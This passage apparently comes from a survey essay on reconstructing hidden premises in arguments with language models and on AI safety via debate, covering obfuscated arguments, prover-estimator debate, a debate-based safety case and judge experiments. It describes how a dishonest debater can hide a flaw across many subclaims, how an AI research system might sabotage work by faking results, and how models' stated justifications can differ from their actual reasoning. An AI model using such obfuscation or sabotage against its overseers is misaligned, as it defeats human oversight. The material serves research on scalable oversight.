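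Another worked example, similar to the marijuana argument, is that we should allow abortion because we allow contraception and both prevent the development of a potential human being. The engine's first attempt includes a general premise that any practice with this feature should be allowed if another such practice is. The model that checks faithfulness rejects this premise as too general because it would also cover abstinence, which the arguer did not have in mind.

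The second attempt says only that if contraception and abortion are relevantly similar in this respect, and we allow contraception, then we should allow abortion. That is more faithful to the argument, but no longer general enough for a critic to test with other cases. Govier found the same tension between faithfulness and generality in Hardin's argument about the twentieth child. Here the check for faithfulness moves the engine from a covering generalisation back towards the associated conditional.

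Sometimes the added conditionals are informative. One argument against banning animal experiments has as its premises that they have produced medical breakthroughs, that these could not have come about otherwise, and that animals share our basic biology. The engine adds that if these premises are true, animal experiments save human lives, and that if they save lives, we should not ban them. Many opponents would accept everything except the last conditional, so writing it out shows them where they disagree.

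### Training models to reconstruct arguments

Ryu and colleagues ran this engine on 3,175 arguments, 43 per cent written by people and the rest by language models, to produce a dataset called Arguinas. On average, a reconstruction has about eight premises, and 41 per cent of them are hidden. The hidden share is 52 per cent for arguments from a 2010 debating handbook and 38 per cent for ordinary arguments by OpenAI's models. Ryu and colleagues infer from this difference that language models argue more directly than people.

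The engine has to add premises until the argument is valid, so the 41 per cent figure depends on that standard and doesn't measure how much people leave out. The argument about animal experiments has three stated premises and two added conditionals, so 40 per cent of its premises were added, but someone who thought the stated reasons were good enough would find nothing missing.

Ryu and colleagues then tested whether learning to produce such reconstructions helps small models with other tasks. They trained two Qwen3 "base" models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, first on Arguinas and then on each task, and compared them with models trained only on the task. They also trained two general-purpose "instruct" models on Arguinas alone and compared them with the originals. The table gives the change in score, in points out of 100.

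| Task | Qwen3-4B base | Qwen3-8B base | Qwen3-4B instruct | Qwen2.5-7B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating argument quality | +1.64 | +2.80 | +1.75 | +11.47 |
| Picking the more convincing argument | +0.44 | +0.37 | +2.56 | +0.14 |
| Judging persuasiveness in online debates | +2.23 | +3.40 | +0.92 | +1.95 |
| Argument novelty | +0.53 | +0.34 | +4.29 | −2.20 |
| Choosing the warrant | +4.23 | +0.96 | +2.08 | +4.30 |
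| Legal argument | +11.28 | +8.17 | −3.67 | +1.48 |
| Logical reading questions | +4.85 | +0.95 | −0.25 | +3.65 |

Of the 28 changes, 25 are gains, but 16 of those are below three points. The large gains are mostly in legal argument, where the base models started with low scores, but the instruct version of Qwen3 got worse at the same task. I think this is decent evidence of a small general benefit, though the results are quite noisy.

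Some of the benefit may come from reading more arguments of any kind. To check this, Ryu and colleagues trained the base models on the Arguinas arguments without the reconstructions. On the logical reading questions, the smaller model's score rose from 74.1 to 78.3 with the texts alone, and to only 79.0 with the reconstructions added. On legal argument, its score rose from 47.2 to 48.6 with the texts alone, and to 58.5 with the reconstructions. For the larger model, the texts alone often lowered scores, while the reconstructions raised them. Reconstructions from a cruder process helped less than those from the full engine, which is further evidence that their content matters.

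Training on fallacious arguments harmed later performance, so Ryu and colleagues left them out. They suggest this happened because the test tasks contain few fallacies. The finding is still a little awkward for a method that aims to teach critical thinking, which includes recognising bad arguments.

The study by Ryu and colleagues concerns how models learn, so it does not settle whether an evaluator has to reconstruct an argument to judge it. The models learned from written reconstructions and were then trained or tested on giving answers. A student might similarly benefit from diagramming arguments for a term and afterwards judge most of them without a diagram. Testing whether reconstruction is necessary at the moment of judgement would require varying what the model writes before each answer.

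### Writing the missing steps and checking them by logic

Another line of work uses a language model to supply the missing premises and a solver to judge whether the claim then follows. In their study of enthymemes, Feng and Hunter asked DeepSeek v3.2 to write one, two or three short steps from a reason to a claim. Software translated each sentence into a formula, and a solver checked whether the claim followed. The software treated phrases with similar meanings as equivalent, so "a tiger is walking" could support "a tiger is moving".

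The test used 250 items from the warrant-choice task in which the claim was supposed to follow. With no added premise, the solver found that the claim followed in 28 per cent of cases. Adding the correct human-written warrant raised this only to 29 per cent. Adding one step from DeepSeek raised it to 48 per cent, and adding three raised it to 56 per cent.

The result depends a great deal on how close the added premises come to restating the conclusion, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek understood the arguments better than the people who wrote the warrants. The formulas contain only "and" and "not", so in most cases a claim follows only if each of its parts closely matches something in the premises. "Comments sections are a welcome distraction from my work" doesn't look much like "Comment sections have not failed", although a reader sees the connection at once. A chain of steps that moves towards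 the claim is likely to end up using similar words.

To create wrong answers, Feng and Hunter also had DeepSeek write chains from the same reasons to a neutral or opposite claim, and it wrote these as readily as the right ones. A plausible chain from a model is therefore no better evidence that an argument is good than a connecting premise from a human annotator.

In the follow-up on argument graphs, Feng and Hunter told DeepSeek v3.2, since replaced by V4, whether a reason supported or attacked the claim before it wrote any added premises. A solver then classified 420 pairs of statements from short argumentative texts by whether the claim followed from the other statement, contradicted it or was unrelated. Its accuracy rose from 43 per cent with no added premises to a peak of 56 per cent with four steps, where guessing would give 33 per cent. But DeepSeek had been given the answer for the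 supporting and attacking pairs, and wrote no steps for the unrelated ones. The improvement therefore shows that the solver can partly recover an answer the model was given. This is useful for setting out a known connection in logical form, but not for finding out whether a connection exists.

In one example, the reason is that landfills smell and the claim is that they are a bad way of dealing with rubbish. DeepSeek connects the two in six steps, which cover poor decomposition, harmful gases, polluted air, human health and inadequate management. The last step is that inadequate management makes landfills a bad solution. Feng and Hunter always discard the last step because it often repeats the claim. The other five include several factual statements that someone who merely dislikes the smell never made. If one is false, the chain fails, but the smell may still be a good reason.

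### Checking one step at a time

Mathematical solutions offer a simpler test, because each step should follow from what the solver has already written. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (2025), Sagnik Mukherjee and colleagues had language models identify the earlier steps that each new step depended on, then check the new step against only those. Accuracy at identifying errors rose by 6 to 16 percentage points.

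They also distinguished a step that is wrong in itself from one that follows correctly from an earlier mistake. If a student miscalculates the price of one ticket and then correctly multiplies it by four, the total is wrong, but the second step follows from the first. A judge who checks only whether each statement is true would mark both steps as errors, and so would not distinguish a false premise from a faulty inference.

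The method selects the relevant statements from those already written, without adding hidden premises, and a model then judges directly whether the next statement follows. Some of the apparent benefit of reconstruction may therefore come from arranging an argument clearly rather than from supplying missing premises. That interpretation has limits, because a step in school mathematics rarely depends on a disputed principle. In the marijuana argument, the two relevant premises are easy to pick out, and the difficulty is in judging whether the conclusion follows from them. Newer models also outperform those that Mukherjee and colleagues tested.

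### Putting critical questions to models

In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (September 2026), Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert used Walton's critical questions to test how well models can defend their own arguments. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no agreed answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the argument scheme in each reply and adapted that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma. The model that had given the reply then had to answer them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored the answers for acceptability, relevance and sufficiency, the general standard applied through critical questions.

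About 18 per cent of the defences failed on at least one criterion. Almost none failed on relevance and few on acceptability, so most failed because their grounds were insufficient. False premises were unlikely to begin with, though, because the dilemmas contain few facts that a model could get wrong. Critical questions can evidently expose weak links without anyone writing a hidden premise. But Henselmans and colleagues did not have the judges score the original arguments without the questions, so we cannot tell how many of the weak links the judges would have found by reading the arguments directly.

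The two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6 per cent of cases, and a person settled the others. Because most defences pass, chance alone would produce much of this agreement. Two judges who each failed 18 per cent of defences at random would agree about 70 per cent of the time. Agreement was much lower for the two models with the most failures. The judges disagreed on 29 per cent of the defences by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 30 per cent of those by Llama 3.3.

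These two models failed 55 and 51 per cent of the time, against 1 per cent for GPT-5.4. Some of Llama's failures occurred because it did not follow the required format. Claude was both a judge and one of the models tested, but GPT-5.4 found Claude's defences insufficient about as often as Claude did. The other models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Mistral Large. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have already released successors to their models.

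Defences with poor scores were about as long as good ones, but contained more words such as "might" and "could", roughly 13 per thousand words against 9. Many of the failing models had weakened their position in response to a question, and few had contradicted themselves. Whether weakening a position is a fault depends on the question. Someone who recommends telling a patient the truth should become less sure after learning that the patient has asked not to know. Toulmin would call an added "probably" a qualifier and regard it as part of a good argument. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring does not distinguish between justified and evasive changes of position.

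They also compared each model's reasoning before its verdict, where it was visible, with the justification it gave afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did all the classifying, assigned the two to different argument schemes in 20 to 42 per cent of dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences were somewhat more common in the justifications. Some of the differences may come from inconsistency in the classifying. But if they are mostly real, the argument a model presents is often not the one that led to its verdict, and in those cases finding the hidden premises of the presented argument would not reveal what the model relied on. Hitchcock's distinction between the arguer's assumptions and the argument's assumptions applies to models too.

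### Showing people the inferred warrant

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) presents a system that leaves the verdict to people. A language model extracts claims, evidence, warrants and rebuttals from a collection of documents and arranges them in a diagram using Toulmin's categories. When no document states a warrant, the model can propose one, which the system marks as inferred. The user can question, replace or remove it, and the model's suggestions enter the user's argument only if the user approves them.

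In one example of the system's use, a researcher wants to know whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients. The system finds sixteen pieces of evidence in favour and four against, but twelve of the sixteen come from studies of mice. In the one large clinical trial, 27.7 per cent of patients responded to the combination that included the drug, compared with 36.0 per cent on the existing treatment alone. The step from mice to patients is an inferred warrant that none of the papers states. Seeing this warrant, the researcher questions whether the mouse results apply to patients and narrows her claim to mice.

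This is a good case for stating a warrant, because counting the evidence would have given the wrong answer. It is also an easy one, since medical researchers know that results in mice often fail to carry over to people, and one of the papers warned of it. Even without a diagram, many researchers would have hesitated over the link, though a hurried reader of a list of sixteen supporting findings might not have.

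Vink and colleagues also showed the system to a data analyst, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist. All four recognised the kinds of reasoning in the diagram, but said it did not settle how much each piece of evidence should count. The lawyer pointed out that one Supreme Court decision can outweigh any number of lower-court decisions. A warrant that precedents support a conclusion would apply to all of these decisions and would not show this difference in weight.

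Vink and colleagues say that an explicit argument is not necessarily a correct one. The analyst worried about losing control, because working through the documents was also how the analyst came to understand them. The designers recruited the four experts through their own contacts, guided them through the system for an hour, and did not compare it with an ordinary chatbot or with reading alone. The study is therefore evidence that professionals find inferred warrants understandable, but it does not show whether seeing them improves judgement.

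## How AI debate protocols handle the step from reasons to conclusion

The cancer researcher using Vink and colleagues' system could question the warrant from mice to patients because she already knew her field. AI debate has to work for judges who know much less than the systems they are judging. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues present as a claim to test in each setting.

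"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They stop when neither expects another statement to change the judge's mind. Neither has discussed the beaches or the weather, because each answers only the other's last point. If both are skilled, the line of argument they follow is the one that matters most, and its outcome is evidence about the lines they skipped.

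Counting primes is a more exact example of how a dispute narrows. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below about a million. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. They then split that half in the same way. After twenty halvings they are arguing about a single number, and the judge, who until then has only had to add and subtract, checks whether it is prime.

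In this example the link between the smaller claims and the larger one is addition, which the judge can check at every stage. Irving and colleagues also consider a proof thousands of pages long in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their dispute to one short inference, that there is only one "free functor" because it is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor" and there is only one of each. A judge who understands none of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows. So in the 2018 proposal the judge finally judges a link directly, after the debaters have made it as easy to judge as they can.

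Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical. They also worry about conclusions that rest on several kinds of evidence, since a debate follows a single line of argument. One debater could summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but Irving and colleagues are unsure about other cases. The marijuana argument is one of those cases, because no rule like addition determines how much weight the comparison with alcohol should get.

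### Making the link something to debate

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), tested debate with human debaters on physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, but informal debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each. The dishonest debater often broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true, so a judge who checked every claim would have found nothing wrong.

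Barnes and colleagues therefore wrote stricter rules. In each round, both debaters support their positions with two to four short claims, and then each may object to the other's argument. An objection can target one claim or the overall structure of the argument. The other debater then concedes or challenges it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

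In their worked example, a dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. After one round, the dispute has narrowed to the number of primes up to 10, which the dishonest debater says is five and the honest debater says is four. To defend five, the dishonest debater might claim that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, both claims are true, but the total is wrong because 5 is counted twice. If it excludes 5, the second claim is false, because the only prime left is 7.

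| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Are there two primes in it? | Do the claims support a total of five? | What the honest debater should attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes 5 | Yes, 5 and 7 | No, because 5 counts twice | The link |
| Starts above 5 | No, only 7 | Yes | The claim about two primes |

If the objection could target only individual claims, the dishonest debater could safely choose the meaning that includes 5. But the objection can also target the argument's structure, so neither meaning is safe.

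Later that year, in *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano added a standard "meta-debate question" to every argument: given the answers in this round, which answer to the main question is better? An honest debater who accepts all the claims but thinks they are misleading can choose this question for the next round and explain why.

### Cross-examination

In the prime example, the honest debater still has to find out what "between" means, and the dishonest one has an incentive to choose a meaning only after hearing the objection. Barnes and colleagues encountered this problem in a debate about an iceberg in a tub, with a bubble of air inside the ice. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but this does not imply an overflow because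 the bubble no longer displaces any. If "the iceberg" includes the air, displacing more water would imply an overflow, but the iceberg does not displace more. Whichever step the honest debater challenged, the dishonest one could adopt the meaning that made that step correct.

Their solution is to let a debater question a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made the statement. The copy does not know which step the debater will challenge, so it cannot tailor its answer. If it answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the link, and if it answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim about displacement. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the inconsistency. Human debaters can't copy themselves, so Barnes and colleagues suggest using a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate.

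Questioning a saved copy of a debater improves on Gilbert's method of questioning, which lets arguers adopt a new principle with each answer. The copy has to answer for the argument as it stood when the copy was saved. But questioning a saved copy is possible only when the debater is software, because only software can have its past states questioned at will.

### Does a new link appear?

Suppose both sides in a debate about legalising marijuana accept the two premises about alcohol, and the opponent chooses the meta-debate question, whether these facts favour legalisation. The supporter now needs reasons why they do, perhaps that the law should treat similar drugs alike and that alcohol and marijuana are similar in the ways that matter. The opponent may reply that legalising alcohol was a mistake. The new round also has its own meta-debate question, whether the supporter's new reasons support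 the claim that the original facts favour legalisation. Nothing in the logic prevents this from going on for ever, like the entries in the Tortoise's notebook.

Debate protocols stop the regress by limiting the number of rounds. The early version sets a maximum. In the later version, a debater who wants another round has to give up a small part of their score, and the debate ends when neither is willing to. Barnes and Christiano introduced this deduction because a dishonest debater could otherwise ask the same question again and again. It would also deter Lewis Carroll's Tortoise, who concedes every conditional and so could not win the extra rounds he asked for. When the rounds end, the judge decides directly between the remaining positions. Under the early rules, the judge also considers which objections a debater conceded.

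Structured debate therefore uses something from each of the three positions in argumentation theory. It turns the link into a claim, as deductivists do, and the claim is close to the argument's associated conditional. But the debaters then have to give reasons for it, and "the law should treat similar drugs alike" is what Toulmin would call a warrant. At the end, the judge decides without any further premise or rule. The nearest precedent is Toulmin's remark that people need to justify a step only when someone challenges it, though structured debate also penalizes challenges. The penalty makes it likely that the judge settles a link that neither side thinks worth disputing further, which is some reason to expect the question to be easy but does not guarantee it.

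### Flaws that nobody can find

These protocols assume that an honest debater who faces a bad argument knows where to attack it. Irving and colleagues proved that, in theory, debate lets a judge with limited computing power settle far more problems than checking written proofs would, but they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes ran into the problem while playing both sides of a physics debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. The dishonest side used the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong, because its conclusion would allow a perpetual motion machine, but could not say which step was at fault.

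The simplest example of what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. An honest debater can show with a quick test that it is not prime. The dishonest debater says that it is, and splits the possible factors into those below some number X and those above it, claiming that neither group contains one. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but finding out which would be a step towards factoring the number, which is far harder than testing whether it is prime. The honest debater has to guess which claim to challenge, and the dishonest one then splits that group again.

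The formal version shows how a flaw can be hidden in the link from premise to conclusion. A debater defending a false statement F chooses a statement A that is equally likely to be true or false, and argues "A, and if A then F", with "if" in the logician's sense. If A is true, the conditional is false, and if A is false, the conditional counts as true. Exactly one of the two is therefore wrong, but a debater who does not know whether A is true cannot tell which. Each half can then be split the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements and only one is false, so a judge who examines one of them will almost certainly find it correct.

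A judge who asked whether A is any *reason* for F would not be fooled by an unrelated A. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe for practical debates, the dishonest debater should therefore choose a related claim that would support the answer, is probably true if the answer is right, and has an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. Using such claims, Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

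Honest arguments can be long and intricate, so a judge cannot simply distrust arguments of that kind. Barnes and Christiano drew trees of two honest physics arguments, and each had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. Because doubt accumulates over steps, a judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single claim to favour the honest side. They thought this was probably unreasonable to expect. They concluded that judges can rely on debate only for arguments that are short enough to search at random, or robust enough to stay correct unless they contain many flaws.

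One alternative to breaking arguments down in stages is the protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). One debater writes out the entire argument, the other points to one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) illustrates this with a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. The review's plan specifies which studies to include and how to combine them, and the judge might have to decide only whether one study has a clear methodological flaw. If an AI system also writes the plan, it must justify the plan step by step, so its opponent can attack the link from reasons to conclusion there. But a person must be able to judge every step, and the full list of steps may be far too long to write.

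### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the stages but no longer requires the honest critic to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, divides a claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, estimates the probability of each. Alice then chooses one subclaim for the next round and bets that Bob's estimate is too high or too low. In the last round, a human judgement settles the bet.

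Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims that must all be true, knowing that one is false but not which. Bob doesn't know which either, so he assigns each a 90 per cent probability of being true. If Alice bets that one of these probabilities is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten, when the subclaim is true, and loses 0.9 when it is false. She makes nothing on average from this bet or the opposite one, because the argument that hides the flaw from Bob also hides it from her.

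Bob also has to estimate the probability that all the subclaims are true. If ten statements each have a 90 per cent chance of being true, the probability that all ten are true could be anywhere from 0 to 90 per cent. Bob's answer here is 0 because he thinks exactly one is false. In each round, the protocol compares his estimate for a claim with the one implied by his figures for its subclaims, and Alice can win points by predicting which is higher if they differ. Rewards are larger in later rounds, so an honest Alice who catches Bob at any stage gains more than she lost earlier.

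Bob can use the same figures against an honest Alice. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, but he gives each a probability of 90 per cent and insists that one is false. He has rejected a correct conclusion while being wrong by only 10 percentage points on each subclaim, so Alice gains very little by exposing him. The protocol can reward honest provers properly only if their arguments are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims never greatly affect the conclusion.

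Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of asking whether most published studies show a drug to be effective, when two thirds of them do. To reverse the answer, Bob has to overturn a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, so he has to be wrong by about 0.25 on each favourable study. If there were 66 favourable studies and the conclusion needed all of them to be right, an error of about 0.015 on each would be enough to reverse it.

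This fits poorly with deductive reconstruction, which usually produces a list of premises that are all necessary. Each added premise makes the argument less stable in this sense. An argument that rests on several independent pieces of evidence is more stable, although none of them makes it valid.

An honest Alice with a stable argument can always win if she can answer the subclaims. An honest Bob can, on average, keep a dishonest Alice from winning, even if her argument is unstable, and he doesn't need much more computation than she uses. So when an argument is unstable, the protocol errs towards rejecting good arguments rather than accepting bad ones.

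The debaters do not argue about the link, however. A fixed rule, such as "all of these must be true" or "most of these must be true", determines the answer to a claim from the answers to its subclaims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) builds on this protocol. It requires that all parties agree on the rule at the start and that people can easily verify that the rule gives the right answer. The rule is in effect a warrant, and somebody has to judge it before the debate begins. For example, if companies leave their unfavourable drug trials unpublished, most published studies may support a useless drug. Under the majority rule, the debaters could examine any study, but not whether a majority of studies is enough to support the conclusion.

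### How far this solves the problem

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarised the protocol in a post called *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In response, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes thought the difficulty had always been telling honest complicated arguments from dishonest ones, and a protocol can stay safe by rejecting both. Barnes allowed that there may usually be a stable argument for what the debaters know, and that honest debaters in the earlier experiments may have made too little use of independent evidence. It is still an open question how often such arguments exist in practice.

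The proof has other limits. It shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs the strategy needs to know the right answers, so training would have to find the strategy some other way. The bound on Bob's computation also grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, which limits the result to rounds with few subclaims. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The first version had an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors have since corrected by changing the definition of stability.

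Li and colleagues remove the restriction to averages. In their protocol, Alice also says which subclaims are true, and Bob either disputes one or objects that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. If Alice falsely claims a majority by saying that two thirds of the studies support her, at least a quarter of those must be misreported, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a misreported one at random. If she claims 50 studies out of 99, a single error would reverse the result, and Bob can win by objecting to that. His objection is about the link between the subclaims and the conclusion, but he accepts that the conclusion follows and objects only that small errors in the subclaims could reverse it.

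With three levels of subclaims like the first example, Bob catches a lie about once in 64 debates, so 300 debates would expose it with 99 per cent probability. With 99 subclaims at every level, checking everything would mean examining 970,299 claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Arguments in which every step is essential, as in most mathematical proofs, therefore still take a lot of work to check by debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking those steps with proof-checking software such as Lean and keeping debate for less exact evidence.

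### What the safety-case sketch asks of human judges

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show to rely on debate training. They imagine a system that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the work, for instance by faking results. They argue that debate training could keep the system's errors tolerably rare in a setting where a few errors can't do great harm, but they don't think anyone can yet make this argument convincingly. They leave out questions that involve value judgements, which would exclude the marijuana argument.

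The sketch treats debate as a shortcut for a process too large to run, in which debaters set out every possible argument and counterargument and human judges rule on each line. It must therefore show that this full process would mostly reach the truth. Some truths may have no step-by-step argument. For example, a researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running may come from long experience. A term might also change its meaning between subclaims, making an invalid argument look valid, and judges who see only the final small claims might never notice. Cross-examination guards against this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it, and Buhl and colleagues hope later protocols will combine the two.

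The safety case sketch has stricter rules about the links between its own claims than the debates it describes do. Where subclaims do not logically imply a claim, the developer must add a side-claim explaining why they are enough, as in Assurance 2.0. The sketch relaxes this rule where the developer could reword the subclaims so that they would imply the claim.

Buhl and colleagues do not require perfect judges. They expect random mistakes to cancel out over training, so they are concerned with systematic ones, such as a shared bias or a tendency to fall for a certain kind of bad reasoning. The verdicts in training come mostly from a model that imitates human judges, so they need to show both that people are not too often wrong in the same direction and that the model copies people accurately. The model might even misrepresent people's judgments on purpose. They expect the quality of the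 human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. They suggest testing people in trial debates on subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, but acknowledge that judges who do well there may do worse elsewhere, and that it is unclear how low the error needs to be.

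## How reliably human and model judges decide AI debates

Buhl and colleagues suggest testing judges in trial debates on questions with known answers. Researchers have run such trials since 2022, and debate has helped some judges but not others. A judge can reach the wrong verdict by lacking a fact or by misjudging what the facts support. If the debaters know things the judge doesn't, a good result may show only that they supplied the missing facts. Debates in which the judge already has the relevant information are therefore a better test of whether the judge can tell what the facts support.

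### Quotations with and without arguments

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, had 194 online workers judge answers to questions about science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Writers who had read the story argued for an answer in up to 500 characters and chose one to three quotations as evidence. The judges had 90 seconds to look at the story and decide. They did worst with the story alone and best when they also saw the quotations for both answers but not the arguments.

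The arguments may have failed to help because the writers never replied to each other. Parrish and colleagues therefore added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), chose 16 judges who had done well in a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. The judges were right 74.8 per cent of the time with quotations alone, 72.8 per cent with the arguments added, and 72.2 per cent with the counter-arguments as well. These differences could easily be due to chance, but they give no sign that the arguments helped.

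None of the debate experiments below shows a warrant to some judges and hides it from others. The comparison by Parrish and colleagues comes closest, because judges who see only quotations have to work out how each one supports an answer. In one story, the judges had to say what an alien ship was mainly concerned with. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, then added that wanting captives unharmed is "typical of bounty hunters". Judges who saw only the quotation would probably not have thought of this warrant. Stating a warrant can therefore make a wrong answer more tempting as well as easier to criticise.

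But the arguments also differed from bare warrants in that they retold parts of the story, and their writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer. A neutral statement of what each side was assuming might have helped judges more than two arguments written to persuade them. An experimenter could test this by giving all the judges the same debate and adding such a statement for half of them.

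### When only the debaters have read the text

Later experimenters hid the story from the judge completely. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges were less accurate with an adviser than with a debate when experimenters made the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time. In Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, many errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

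Debate has an advantage here because an opponent who has read the story can quote the passage that the adviser left out. A judge who sees a decisive quotation hardly has to assess whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. This advantage shrank when judges could read the story themselves. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this as a sign that some of the gains came from finding evidence and not from better checking.

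Training can improve both the debaters and the judge. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan describes an experiment with versions of Claude 2. The judge could not see the story being debated, but a program checked whether each quotation from it was genuine. The debaters learned to persuade the judge, and the judge learned from the correct answers. The judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent, while judges that saw only the question and the two answers stayed near 67 per cent. The judge may have become better at assessing whether a quotation supports an answer, but the debaters may also have become better at choosing quotations.

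Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that judges became more accurate as debaters became stronger. In one version, each debater spoke only once and never answered the other. The judge was more accurate with models trained by competing in these debates than with two independent advisers each defending an answer in the same format. Training against an opponent evidently affected what the models learned to say.

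### When the judge can see the whole problem

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, programming and logic, where a judge can see the whole problem but may not be able to solve it. Debate had a smaller advantage over a single adviser than in the experiments where judges could not read the story, and judges using debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the questions on their own.

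Elasky and colleagues looked for what makes the difference, using programming problems and the pattern puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. One copy of a model proposed a solution and defended it, while another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table compares the judge's performance with and without the critic. The gain is in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising right and wrong solutions. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem itself.

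| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
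| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's remarks as claims to check. The other two judges tended to summarise those remarks as testimony. Elasky and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. The gain for the larger Qwen models also depends on the wording of the judge's instructions, and fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions.

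Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. For example, a critic can name an input on which the proposed program fails, and the judge can trace the program on that input without needing a general principle or a hidden premise. Similarly, nobody needs one to see that the argument about divisibility by 9 fails for 12. But a judge can check whether a program handles an input correctly, whereas people can argue indefinitely about whether heroin and opium are a fair parallel to marijuana and alcohol.

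In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict on 94 to 99 per cent of solutions whether it saw the whole debate or only the opening speeches. A single good objection was enough for these tasks, so the experiment gives little evidence about protocols that narrow a dispute over many rounds. The problem of obfuscated arguments did not arise.

### Judges who already have an opinion

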